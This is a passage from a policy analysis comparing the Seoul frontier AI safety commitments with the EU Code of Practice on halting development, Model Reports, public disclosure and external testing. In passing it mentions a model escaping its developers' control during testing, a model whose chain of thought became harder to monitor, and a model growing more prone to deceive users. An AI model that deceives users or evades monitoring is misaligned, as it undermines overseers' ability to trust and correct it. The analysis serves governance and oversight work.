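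### What a signatory promises in Measure 4.2

Under the final code, as Samwald and colleagues published it, a signatory "will only proceed" with developing, making available or using a model if it has determined, using the tiers and safety margin in Measure 4.1, that the systemic risks are acceptable.

A second rule applies when the risks are not acceptable, or when the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. The company must then take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks are acceptable, and will remain so, "prior to proceeding". In particular, it will:

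- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (for example through licences or usage restrictions), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- add safety mitigations, security mitigations or both;
- identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance determination.

Unlike paragraph IV, this promise is about conduct from the start. A signatory promises to proceed only if a condition is met, rather than promising to write a process for doing so.

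Measure 4.2 also covers "use" separately from sale. The Seoul text has only "deploy", which it doesn't define, so a company could argue that letting its own engineers work with a model is not deployment. The code's wording leaves much less room for that argument. Signatories must also describe in the Model Report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

The code also requires companies to act earlier. Under paragraph II, a company that signed the Seoul commitments monitors how close its model is to a threshold, but paragraph IV requires no action until the risks reach that threshold. A signatory of the code must act once it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, for example because it plans to connect the model to more powerful tools next month.

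Measure 4.2 of the Code also covers models that customers already have, for which it lists withdrawal and recall. A company that signed the Seoul commitments could infer from "not to deploy" that it should take a dangerous model offline, but the commitments don't mention this. Recall is of little use once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone may have kept a copy, so most of the protection has to come from the decision whether to release it.

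The code is narrower in one respect, because "the market" in EU law means the EU market. A company could therefore comply with the market steps in the list by not launching in the EU, whereas the Seoul companies promised not to deploy an unmanageable model anywhere.

### Did the code drop the last resort?

The most obvious evidence that the promise did not survive is that the Code omits the Seoul sentence committing companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Measure 4.2 also doesn't address a company that has tried every mitigation and failed. It describes a loop of mitigation and assessment, with no deadline and no limit on the number of rounds. The phrase "prior to proceeding" suggests that the company will eventually proceed.

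The list of steps also doesn't mention development. A company can keep a model off the market, add a filter and assess it again without pausing training. If the list were complete, a signatory could keep making an unacceptable model more capable as long as it didn't release it.

The timing of the assessments makes this worse. Taken literally, Measure 4.2 would forbid a company to develop a model before determining that its risks are acceptable. But the full assessment that produces this determination can wait until just before release, and until then the company need only run its lighter tests. It could train a model for months without finding the risks either acceptable or unacceptable.

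The argument that the promise survived starts from the first sentence of Measure 4.2, which lists development first. A company must determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds, so it may not proceed if no mitigation can make them acceptable. The Seoul commitments needed a separate promise not to develop or deploy because their ordinary rule was only a promise to have processes. In the code, that separate promise would mostly repeat the rule.

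That rule still applies alongside the list. The list begins with "in particular", so it gives the most important measures without limiting the company to them, and the general duty is to make the risks acceptable before proceeding. In the recitals, signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. The recitals also call for reading each Measure in light of its purpose, so a company that withheld a model from sale while continuing to scale it up would have a weak case that it had complied.

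The code also partly addresses the timing problem. Under Measure 1.2, a company must widen or deepen its assessment, or start the full process, based on the results of its lighter tests. An alarming result during training should therefore lead to a determination long before release. But the company decides how alarming the result must be, and this is the weakest part of the code's control over development.

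Outside readers have taken the condition literally. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, summarises Measure 4.2 as basing "go/no-go decisions for model development, release, and use" on whether the risks are acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the Measure as relevant guidance under its heading on conditions for halting deployment.

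The Code's wording supports the reading that the promise survived. The duty is stronger on most counts, with a wider scope and an earlier trigger than in the Seoul Commitments, and it no longer depends on a company's intentions. But the Code drops Seoul's explicit statement of what happens when mitigation fails. That statement had some value because the public can understand "we will not build it" more easily than a condition that depends on the acceptance criteria in Measure 4.1.

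The choice of reading matters most for a company that has found a half-trained model's risks unacceptable and wants to keep training. The company must stop if the condition governs, but may continue in private if only the listed steps count. Some of the worst risks don't depend on a release, since thieves could steal the weights or the model could escape its developers' control during testing.

Even on the stricter reading, Measure 4.2 can't forbid all development of a model whose risks are unacceptable. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a kind of development, and the code requires companies to add mitigations like this in such cases. It would be sensible to distinguish work that reduces the risk from work that adds capability, but the code doesn't. A company could try to describe almost any extra training as safety work, since a more capable model may also be better at recognising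 misuse.

### How the wording changed during drafting

This clause changed considerably between drafts of the code. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, included it as Commitment 13, "Development and deployment decisions". Signatories would have committed to establish a process for deciding "whether and how to proceed", and to describe it in their Frameworks.

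Measure 13.1 of that draft, "Conditions for not proceeding", required a company to state in its Framework the conditions under which it would not continue development and deployment because its mitigations were insufficient. The company also had to describe how it would take a model out of service and fall back on another one, with an exception for openly released models. Under Measure 13.2, a company that had decided to stop could resume by adding mitigations and then showing through new risk assessments that the risks were low enough. The loop in the final code is recognisably the same idea.

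This version had much the same strength and weakness as Seoul's paragraph IV. Companies had to write the conditions for stopping in advance, where others could compare them with what happened later. But the draft required them only to describe conditions and processes, and it contained no direct promise to stop. Measure 13.4, on outside input into these decisions, cites the Seoul text by name.

The second draft's notes list two changes to this commitment since the first draft, both made in response to feedback and neither concerning the duty to stop. The drafters added detail on decision processes, including staged deployment, and clarified that companies need not seek outside input, only disclose whether they do.

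In March 2025 the clause became Commitment II.5 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories would compare the results of their risk analysis with their acceptance criteria and use the comparison "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. "Inform" is weak, because a manager can take into account a report that advises against a launch and still launch. The commitment left the details to separate Measures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*, which draws mainly on this draft, has a firmer rule that development or deployment goes ahead "only when risk is deemed acceptable". METR's template also draws on existing company policies, so the firmer rule may come from those.

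The final version of July 2025 is the strictest of the three. In Commitment 4, signatories decide whether to proceed "based on" the acceptance determination, where the third draft used "inform", and Measure 4.2 adds the words "only proceed". The drafters said the third draft was meant to streamline, clarify and simplify the code and add essential details, which doesn't explain a later change of substance. The final code includes no notes on changes and no reason for the firmer wording.

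The drafters also dropped the requirements that the Framework include a section on the conditions for not proceeding and a plan for falling back on another model. A signatory still has to describe its acceptance criteria, how it uses them, and the mitigations that each tier requires. A reader can usually work out from these when the signatory should stop, but the signatory doesn't have to state this explicitly. Staged deployment, which had its own Measure in the second draft, is now one example in a list of possible safety mitigations.

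### An invented model that no mitigation can fix

Suppose a company worries that its models could help criminals shut down power grids. It builds 20 simulated utilities and decides that the risk is intolerable if a model, with all its safeguards in place, can shut down more than 5 of them. This invented example leaves out the safety margin to keep the arithmetic simple.

A third of the way through training, the model shuts down 4 utilities, and the trend suggests that it will pass 5 within weeks. Two thirds of the way through, it shuts down 14. The company pauses and tries refusal training, which brings the figure down to 12. Adding output filters lowers it to 10. Limiting access to vetted customers lowers it only to 8, because an attacker can still take over a customer's account. Nothing the company tries afterwards lowers it further.

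| Stage | Seoul commitments | The code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 utilities, rising fast | Below the threshold, so the company may continue while monitoring the gap | The company can foresee an unacceptable risk, so it must act before proceeding |
| 14 utilities | The company may train further only if it assesses that mitigations would bring the risk below the threshold | The test should lead to a full assessment, and the company may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable |
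| 8 utilities with every known mitigation | The last resort applies: no development or deployment at all | The condition still fails: the company keeps the model off the market and assesses it again after any new mitigation |
| The company wants its own engineers to use the model | Unclear, because the text doesn't define "deploy" | Not allowed, because the condition covers use |
| A year later, still 8 | The ban continues | The ban continues, with no duty to abandon the model |
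| A new mitigation brings the figure to 3 | The company may resume | The company may resume after a new full assessment and acceptance determination |

The outcome is the same for most of the story. Both texts keep the model away from customers for as long as it fails and let the company return to it if a new mitigation works. The code stops the company earlier, when the figure is still 4, and also rules out internal use. The Seoul text requires the company to recognise at some point that mitigation has failed, while the code lets it describe the model as work in progress indefinitely.

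Inside a company, an open loop keeps a team together, with a budget and an interest in concluding that the next test results are good enough. But the company must also protect the shelved model until it securely deletes or publishes the weights, unless an exemption from the code's security duties applies. Publishing would itself have to pass Measure 4.2.

The company could also raise its limit from 5 utilities to 10, which would be easier than inventing a mitigation. Neither text prohibits this, but the company would have to explain, publicly under the Seoul text and to the AI Office under the code, why it raised the limit just after a model failed.

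Neither text clearly covers the next model. Both concern "a model" or "the model", so a company could shelve one model and start training a more capable successor. The successor would need its own assessment, but nothing would stop the company from starting. Anthropic's May 2025 policy was stricter on this point. METR quotes a rule in it against training models of comparable or greater capability while the company could not meet the security standard that an existing model required.

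### Companies that loosened their own promises to stop

Companies applied the Seoul promise unevenly even before any of them retreated from it. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published safety policies, ten of them from the original Seoul companies. Nine of those ten had conditions for halting deployment, but only six had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, and Cohere covered neither, although all four had promised at Seoul not to "develop or deploy".

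Companies that promised to halt development mostly promised a pause. Microsoft's policy was to pause development and deployment until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". Meta's was to stop developing a model at its critical risk level until it had found adequate mitigations. The code's loop resembles these promises more than Seoul's promise not to develop or deploy "at all", which makes it harder to argue that the loop was a special concession.

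Other policies had looser standards for going ahead. OpenAI's policy left the final decision to its chief executive or a delegate, who could accept "any residual risks". Google DeepMind's policy allowed the company to treat a model's security as adequate if it matched the security of other models with similar capabilities, so the standard fell whenever competitors' security was poor.

Anthropic's retreat is the clearest, and it happened in two stages. As quoted by PC Gamer, its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The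 second version, published in October 2024, five months after Seoul, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

The second stage came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet.

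Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post explaining the change. It had found its thresholds hard to apply, because its models passed the quick tests for biological risk but the results didn't prove that the danger was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that some safeguards it might need at higher levels, such as protecting weights from the most capable state hackers, could be impossible for one company to achieve.

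Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it would still delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic can't yet match their safety. Outside these situations, it publishes regular Risk Reports that explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If its case for proceeding depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and in version 3.1 it kept the industry recommendations separate from the commitments that depend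 on competitors.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. Any promise to stop has this weakness when the company that made it also runs the tests, so it applies to paragraph IV and Measure 4.2 as well.

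Paragraph IV does not support the argument about competitors. Its last-resort promise not to develop or deploy makes no exception for a company that fears falling behind, and its ordinary rule depends on whether the risk stays below the threshold, not on whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with either provision, but the company still lists the Seoul commitments among those related to its safety work.

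Anthropic's best defence is in the preamble to the Seoul text, which lets the companies' approaches "(as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" evolve if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did at length. But the preamble allows changes in how companies meet the three outcomes, and the first outcome is that they effectively manage risks. Giving up the promise to stop looks more like a change in the commitment than a change of approach. If the preamble does allow it, a company could drop any promise in paragraph IV by publishing its reasons.

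The code gives a company less room to loosen the promise. Measure 4.2 has no exception for competitors either, and no clause lets signatories depart from it by publishing their reasons. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so loosening the policy didn't reduce its duties as a signatory of the code.

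A signatory could try to bring the competitor argument in through its acceptance criteria, by treating a risk as acceptable when rival models already pose it. Parts of the code allow similar comparisons. A model is exempt from the security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model whose weights anyone can download. The lighter rules for a similarly safe or safer model also rest on a comparison, but the reference model must itself qualify as safe. Measure 4.1 leaves less room for the competitor argument, because the company has to justify how its criteria ensure that the risks from its own model are acceptable. The existence of equally dangerous rivals bears on whether pausing would help, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

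## What must a company tell the regulator and the public?

A company that goes ahead with a model has judged its risks acceptable, and outsiders can check that judgment only if the company explains it. At Seoul, companies promised to explain their judgments mainly to the public and to share sensitive details with governments. A signatory of the EU code gives the AI Office the full explanation and publishes a summary only under certain conditions. The AI Office now learns far more than the Seoul companies promised to tell any government, but the public has a weaker promise than before, although OpenAI, for one, still publishes more than the code clearly requires.

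### The Seoul promise of transparency

In paragraph VII, the companies commit to "provide public transparency" on how they implement paragraphs I to VI. This includes how a company tests its models, where it sets its thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and who inside the company is responsible. It arguably includes failures too, because paragraph VI commits companies to follow the earlier paragraphs. On that reading, a company that skipped a test its Framework called for would have to explain that publicly.

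Under the Seoul commitments, a company may withhold information that would increase risk if published, such as a description of gaps in a model's filters. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information, but only if publication would reveal it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", so trade secrets aren't automatically exempt. The company makes this judgment itself and doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered the societal benefit.

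Paragraph VII adds that the companies "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". It sets no deadline and gives governments no right to request the details.

Only one of the preamble's promises to the public had a deadline. Companies were to publish a Framework by the French summit of February 2025, and some missed it. Ten months after the summit, METR had found published policies from ten of the original sixteen companies. The companies also promised to report what their models can and cannot do, including "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

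### Inside a Model Report

Under Commitment 7 of the code, a signatory writes a Model Report on each model before placing it on the market. One report may cover several models if the assessment of one makes sense only with reference to the others. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) list what the report must contain.

The company first describes the model's architecture, training method and data, what the model can do, and how it differs from the company's other models. It lists the versions on offer and any differences in their risks and safeguards. It must also state how it intends the model to behave, including which principles take priority when instructions conflict, which topics the model should refuse to discuss, and the system prompt, the standing instruction the model receives before a user types anything.

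The core of the report is a "detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company gives its safety margins, explains how it decided to proceed, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Suppose a company accepts a model's cyber risk because its filters stop 95% of test attacks, and it lists a drop below 90% as one of these conditions. If somebody then publishes a trick that gets half of the attacks past the filters, the company must reassess the model.

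The company must back the justification with evidence. It must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. It must also compare the risks with all mitigations in place to the risks from the fully elicited model. This comparison shows the AI Office how much the justification depends on the company's safeguards.

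The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With these, the AI Office can check, for instance, whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because a tool crashed. But five samples will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in 2% of its attempts, five random samples have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including one of those attempts. The AI Office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Two other duties partly make up for this. A company must add any record of a model's actions that materially helps in understanding a risk, and it must supply a sufficiently large random sample if the AI Office asks.

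The company also describes its safety and security mitigations and the limitations of the safety mitigations. The code's example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to spot later. The report also covers the next six months, including the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model further, how its next models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new mitigations it plans. These plans are probably the most commercially sensitive part of the report. Under a recital, the AI Office will treat them as subject to change.

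Measure 7.5 covers developments that matter beyond a single model, such as a more efficient architecture, a method that makes it easier to train a model across many sites, or a chain of thought that people find harder to read. Martino Lena describes a case of the last of these. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a public document about the model's testing, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Under Measure 7.5, the AI Office should receive this kind of information whether or not a company publishes it.

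Finally, the company attaches any available reports from independent external evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outsider took part in testing the model, the company must justify that.

### A calendar for an invented release

Suppose a company plans to release its first model with systemic risk in the EU on Tuesday 14 September 2027. On 1 July it learns that training will pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. In this calendar, the company always waits until the last permitted day, and Monday to Friday count as business days.

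| Date | What the company does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2027 | Notifies the Commission of the model | Two weeks after learning that it will pass the threshold |
| 12 August 2027 | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before release |
| 19 August 2027 | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| 14 September 2027 | Releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
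| 5 October 2027 | Delivers the full Model Report, if it used the permitted delay | 15 business days after release |
| 14 March 2028 | Delivers an updated Model Report | Every six months, for its most capable models |
| 14 September 2028 | Assesses whether its Framework is adequate and whether it followed it | 12 months after release |
| 14 September 2037 | Can stop keeping its documentation on the model | Ten years after release |

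A company "confirms" a Framework by giving it the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The company has to meet both time limits for confirmation, so the earlier deadline applies, which in the example is the one set by the four-week limit. If the company brought the release forward to 5 August, the two-week limit would require confirmation by 22 July, and the Framework would have to reach the AI Office by 29 July.

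The AI Office therefore has the Framework for about a week before release even in the tightest case, but it may not receive the Model Report until release day. The code has no approval step and no waiting period, so the AI Office can't count on examining a company's argument for a model before people in the EU start using it.

A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must provide an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification for proceeding and the information on wider developments, but not the test results, samples or description of mitigations. The AI Office could therefore have a company's conclusions without most of the evidence for up to three weeks. The company must still complete the full assessment before release.

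Some updates are due in less than six months. Suppose the company wants to connect its model to new tools on 30 November 2027. If this materially changes what the model can do, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. It must then give the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. If it confirms the update on Friday 26 November, the AI Office might not receive it until Friday 3 December, three days after customers got the new tools.

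A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model will come out in less than a month. In the example, the company could skip the March update if a more capable model were due on 4 April 2028. A company that replaced its best model every five months might never have to make a six-month update, though it would have to write a report on each new model.

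The company must give the AI Office its Framework without redactions, but it may redact a Model Report where national security laws require it to. This exception could matter for nuclear risks, since OpenAI notes in its public summary that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. An American company that tested a model on classified material might have to leave the results out of its Model Report.

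A company bound only by the Seoul text had one deadline, for publishing its first Framework, and could choose its own dates for almost everything in this calendar.

### Records the AI Office has to ask for

Some information stays with the company until the AI Office requests it. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it is integrated into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The signatory must also keep track of its key decisions on risk and, if it relies on a state-of-the-art method to comply, its reasons for choosing that method. It doesn't have to gather this second set of information in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

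Lapses probably fall into the same category. In its yearly assessment of the Framework, a company must record every instance in which it didn't follow the Framework, and why. It must send the AI Office any resulting update to the Framework, but no Measure expressly requires it to send the assessment. Apart from serious incidents, which have their own reporting rules, the AI Office might learn of a lapse only if it asks. Read broadly, paragraph VII of the Seoul text commits the company to telling the public about lapses.

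The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

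### Why the reports are hard to compare

The AI Office receives reports from every signatory, so it is in the best position to compare them. GovAI's October 2026 report explains why the Office would struggle to compare them on biological risk.

One reason GovAI gives is that companies measure against different baselines. OpenAI's second CBRN tier, for example, concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools, 25% with today's internet, and 40% with a new model. The model quadruples the success rate relative to 2021 tools and raises it by 60% relative to today's internet, so two companies could truthfully report different figures for identical models.

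Companies also set different risk thresholds. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 falls below Anthropic's "CB-2" threshold. That threshold concerns helping experts pursue novel biological weapons. According to the same paper, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's critical level for CBRN risks but had reached a lower alert threshold.

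GovAI found two other gaps. Companies mostly evaluate a model in the form they offer to ordinary customers. They give less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users access that others don't get, although such access can materially change a model's biological risk. The AI Office also has little information about how companies monitor and respond to worrying biological findings before and after release.

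The GovAI report makes nine recommendations, with five priorities for providers:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release;
- report how well safeguards perform and how robust they are against biological misuse;
- tie each capability threshold to a named response;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps with biological tasks.

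The code already gives the AI Office some basis for asking for these things. For example, a Model Report must cover differences in risk between versions of a model, and a version for vetted users should count as one of these. The report must also describe the limits of the safety mitigations, though not necessarily in numbers. GovAI presents its recommendations as ways to meet the code's general requirements, but says that some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

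The standard format would help comparison the most, provided that it also fixed the baseline. If companies filled in the same form but chose their own baselines, the two figures in the laboratory example would look comparable and still mean different things. A fixed format could also make companies slower to adopt better tests, a risk that the code's general wording avoids. That risk is probably acceptable for a few basic measurements, since companies could still report their newer tests alongside them.

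A common format wouldn't determine what belongs in a report. A signatory has to provide all evaluation results "relevant to understanding" the risks, and it makes the initial decision about which results are relevant. Martino Lena argues that a company can therefore meet the code's requirements while disclosing little, and that extensive disclosure is voluntary.

### What the public gets under the code

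Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. The signatory may remove material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. Similarly safe or safer models are largely exempt.

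In paragraph VII of the Seoul text, the companies promised to be open unless they had a good reason not to be, whereas Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only when there is a reason to. The code's commercial exception is also wider, because a signatory doesn't have to weigh its secrets against the benefit to society. The code sets no date for publishing a summary, so every deadline in the calendar above concerns the Commission or the AI Office.

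How much a company must publish under Measure 10.2 depends on when publication counts as "necessary". The wording favours publication, because it specifies that publication "is not necessary" for similarly safe or safer models. That exemption would be pointless if companies could normally publish nothing about other models. A company could argue that publication is hardly ever necessary because the AI Office already has the full report and can check it. But outside researchers may catch mistakes that the company and the regulator miss, and other developers can learn from a published assessment. Still, the company applies the test first, and it can satisfy the Measure with a short document.

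Under the code, a Model Report summary can omit the safety margins, the reasons for proceeding and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It can also omit much of what the Seoul companies promised to report about capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is unsuited to giving medical advice may find nothing useful in a summary about systemic risks. The AI Office gets a description of the model's capabilities and expected uses, but it can't simply pass this on, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to whatever companies send it.

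Other parts of the AI Act fill some of the gap. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities or for companies that build products on the model. Every provider must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. None of the Seoul commitments specifically covers such a summary.

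### OpenAI's public summary

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a public summary of a Framework can look like. It is also OpenAI's "Frontier AI Framework" under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the code may not be the only reason it is public.

The summary is about twenty pages long. It covers which risks OpenAI assesses, how it defines most of its tiers, and its commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough mitigations. OpenAI also promises to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of a material update. This is close to the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly, but with a deadline that neither the Seoul commitments nor the Code contains.

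The summary describes OpenAI's mitigations in general, without assigning them to tiers as the full Framework must. OpenAI also publishes the Preparedness Framework, which covers its own approach to severe risks and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who wants to know how OpenAI would treat a particular model has to read both documents and work out which definition applies.

OpenAI's public wording on updating Model Reports is looser than the code's. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory provides an updated report every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI says it will "determine whether to update" its report every six months, and that no update is necessary if the model's capabilities haven't "materially changed". The code's exception for unchanged models applies only if capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same. If a model had become slightly more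 prone to deceive its users but no more capable, the code would require a scheduled update, but OpenAI's wording would not.

The gap may be small in practice. OpenAI separately promises an update whenever it has reason to believe the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, which would cover the most worrying changes. Its full Framework may also follow the code more closely than its summary does, and the code applies to OpenAI however it words the summary. Still, the public can't check the summary against the full document.

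OpenAI publishes more than this summary. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites the system cards OpenAI releases with major models and its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI says it has published system cards "for years", so the practice predates the code. The cards also contain more detail about individual models than the minimum Measure 10.2 sets for a summary.

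### Has the public lost ground?

Judged by its wording alone, the code provides for less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments. The one clear improvement is that when a company has to publish a summary of a Model Report, the summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations, a minimum that paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments doesn't set.

It makes sense to put the regulator first because some of the most useful evidence, such as transcripts of a model helping with a biological attack, should never be public. A company is also likely to be more open about the weaknesses of its safeguards if competitors and attackers can't read the report. The Seoul commitments allow companies to share details privately, but let them decide with whom and when.

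But confidential reports are useful only to the extent that the AI Office can read, compare and challenge them, and GovAI's findings suggest that comparison is still difficult. Public documents let other people help. Martino Lena could criticise how OpenAI counted refusals and handled the loss of monitorability only because OpenAI had published a system card. METR's comparison of company policies on halting development also relied on published documents.

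The nine original Seoul companies that signed the safety chapter are still bound by both texts, at least morally. If one of them replaced its system cards with two-page summaries of its Model Reports, it would probably break its Seoul promise to report its models' capabilities and limitations, but it might still comply with Measure 10.2 of the Code.

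## Must outsiders test the model?

A Model Report is almost entirely the company's account of its own tests. Outsiders can find problems that the company's staff missed or had reasons not to look for. The Seoul commitments encourage outside testing but don't oblige a company to arrange it for any particular model. Under the code, independent evaluators must test a model for each of its systemic risks before release, unless one of two exceptions applies. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond both texts by giving some evaluators access to the inside of the company.

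### What the companies promised at Seoul

The firmest Seoul promise on outside testing is in the preamble. In AGORA's copy, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" of their frontier models for "severe and novel threats". The text doesn't specify which models this covers, how long the testing should last or who counts as external, so a company could keep its promise of external testing by paying two freelancers to red-team a model for an afternoon.

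Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, companies assessing a model's risks "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. A company that has never invited outsiders to test its model has no external results to consider.

In paragraph VIII, the companies commit to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether their Frameworks are adequate, and checking whether they follow them. These actors may be governments, civil society groups, academics or members of the public. A company that involves nobody can comply by saying so, but the commitment still has some value because that admission may be embarrassing. The paragraph doesn't specify who should receive the explanation, but it comes under the outcome on transparency to "external actors,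 including governments".

### The default in Appendix 3.5

Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, as Samwald and colleagues published it, a signatory "will ensure" that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to the company's own testing. This duty covers each systemic risk the company has identified, including at least the four specified ones. The tests are part of the full assessment, so the company must arrange them before placing the model on the market, and again when it repeats the assessment, unless the earlier results still hold. The outside evaluators must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the company's own testers.

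One evaluator may cover several risks, but few are likely to be experts on both nerve agents and election propaganda. The code doesn't specify how many tests the outsiders run, and they can't veto the release. The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and explains in the Model Report whether and how the outsiders' input affected that decision.

An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect this freedom. To be qualified, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and appropriate information security. If it needs access to commercially confidential information, it must also agree to protect it.

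The code bars evaluators from being financially dependent on the company, but it lets the company pay them and doesn't define what share of an evaluator's income would make it dependent. The company also chooses its evaluators and may be tempted to pick those who are easiest to work with. It has to explain its choice in the Model Report, but only in terms of the evaluators' qualifications.

### When a company can do without outsiders

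The exception for similarly safe or safer models applies to each risk separately. If a new version of a chatbot is no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking, the company could skip outside tests for biological weapons but would still need them for cyber offence.

Under this exception, the company itself compares its model with a reference model, using light-weight benchmarks and its knowledge of both. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore release a model without outside testing because it resembles an older model that outsiders never tested either.

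The other exception is for a company that has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead, but when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must account for the uncertainty the missing tests may add. The obvious way is to widen the safety margin, though the code doesn't specify by how much.

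A company could abuse this exception fairly easily. It decides whether a candidate is qualified, and it can turn down anyone who refuses its confidentiality terms. It could also offer so little time or money that good evaluators decline. The code makes such abuse harder to defend, because the company must provide adequate resources and justify in the Model Report why the exception applied. But if the search fails, the company itself decides how much to allow for the missing evaluation, and it may well prefer that to delaying a launch by a month.

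### What evaluators get before release

Evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of support as the company's own testing teams. Appendix 3.4 lists them:

- Access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chains of thought, its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations.
- Information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results.
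- Time to design, run and analyse the tests. The code's example is that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Enough computing power, staff and engineering help, partly to find bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

The version with the fewest mitigations is often a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Testers who ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen may learn only that it refuses, but with a helpful-only model they can find out what the chatbot could do for somebody who got past the refusals.

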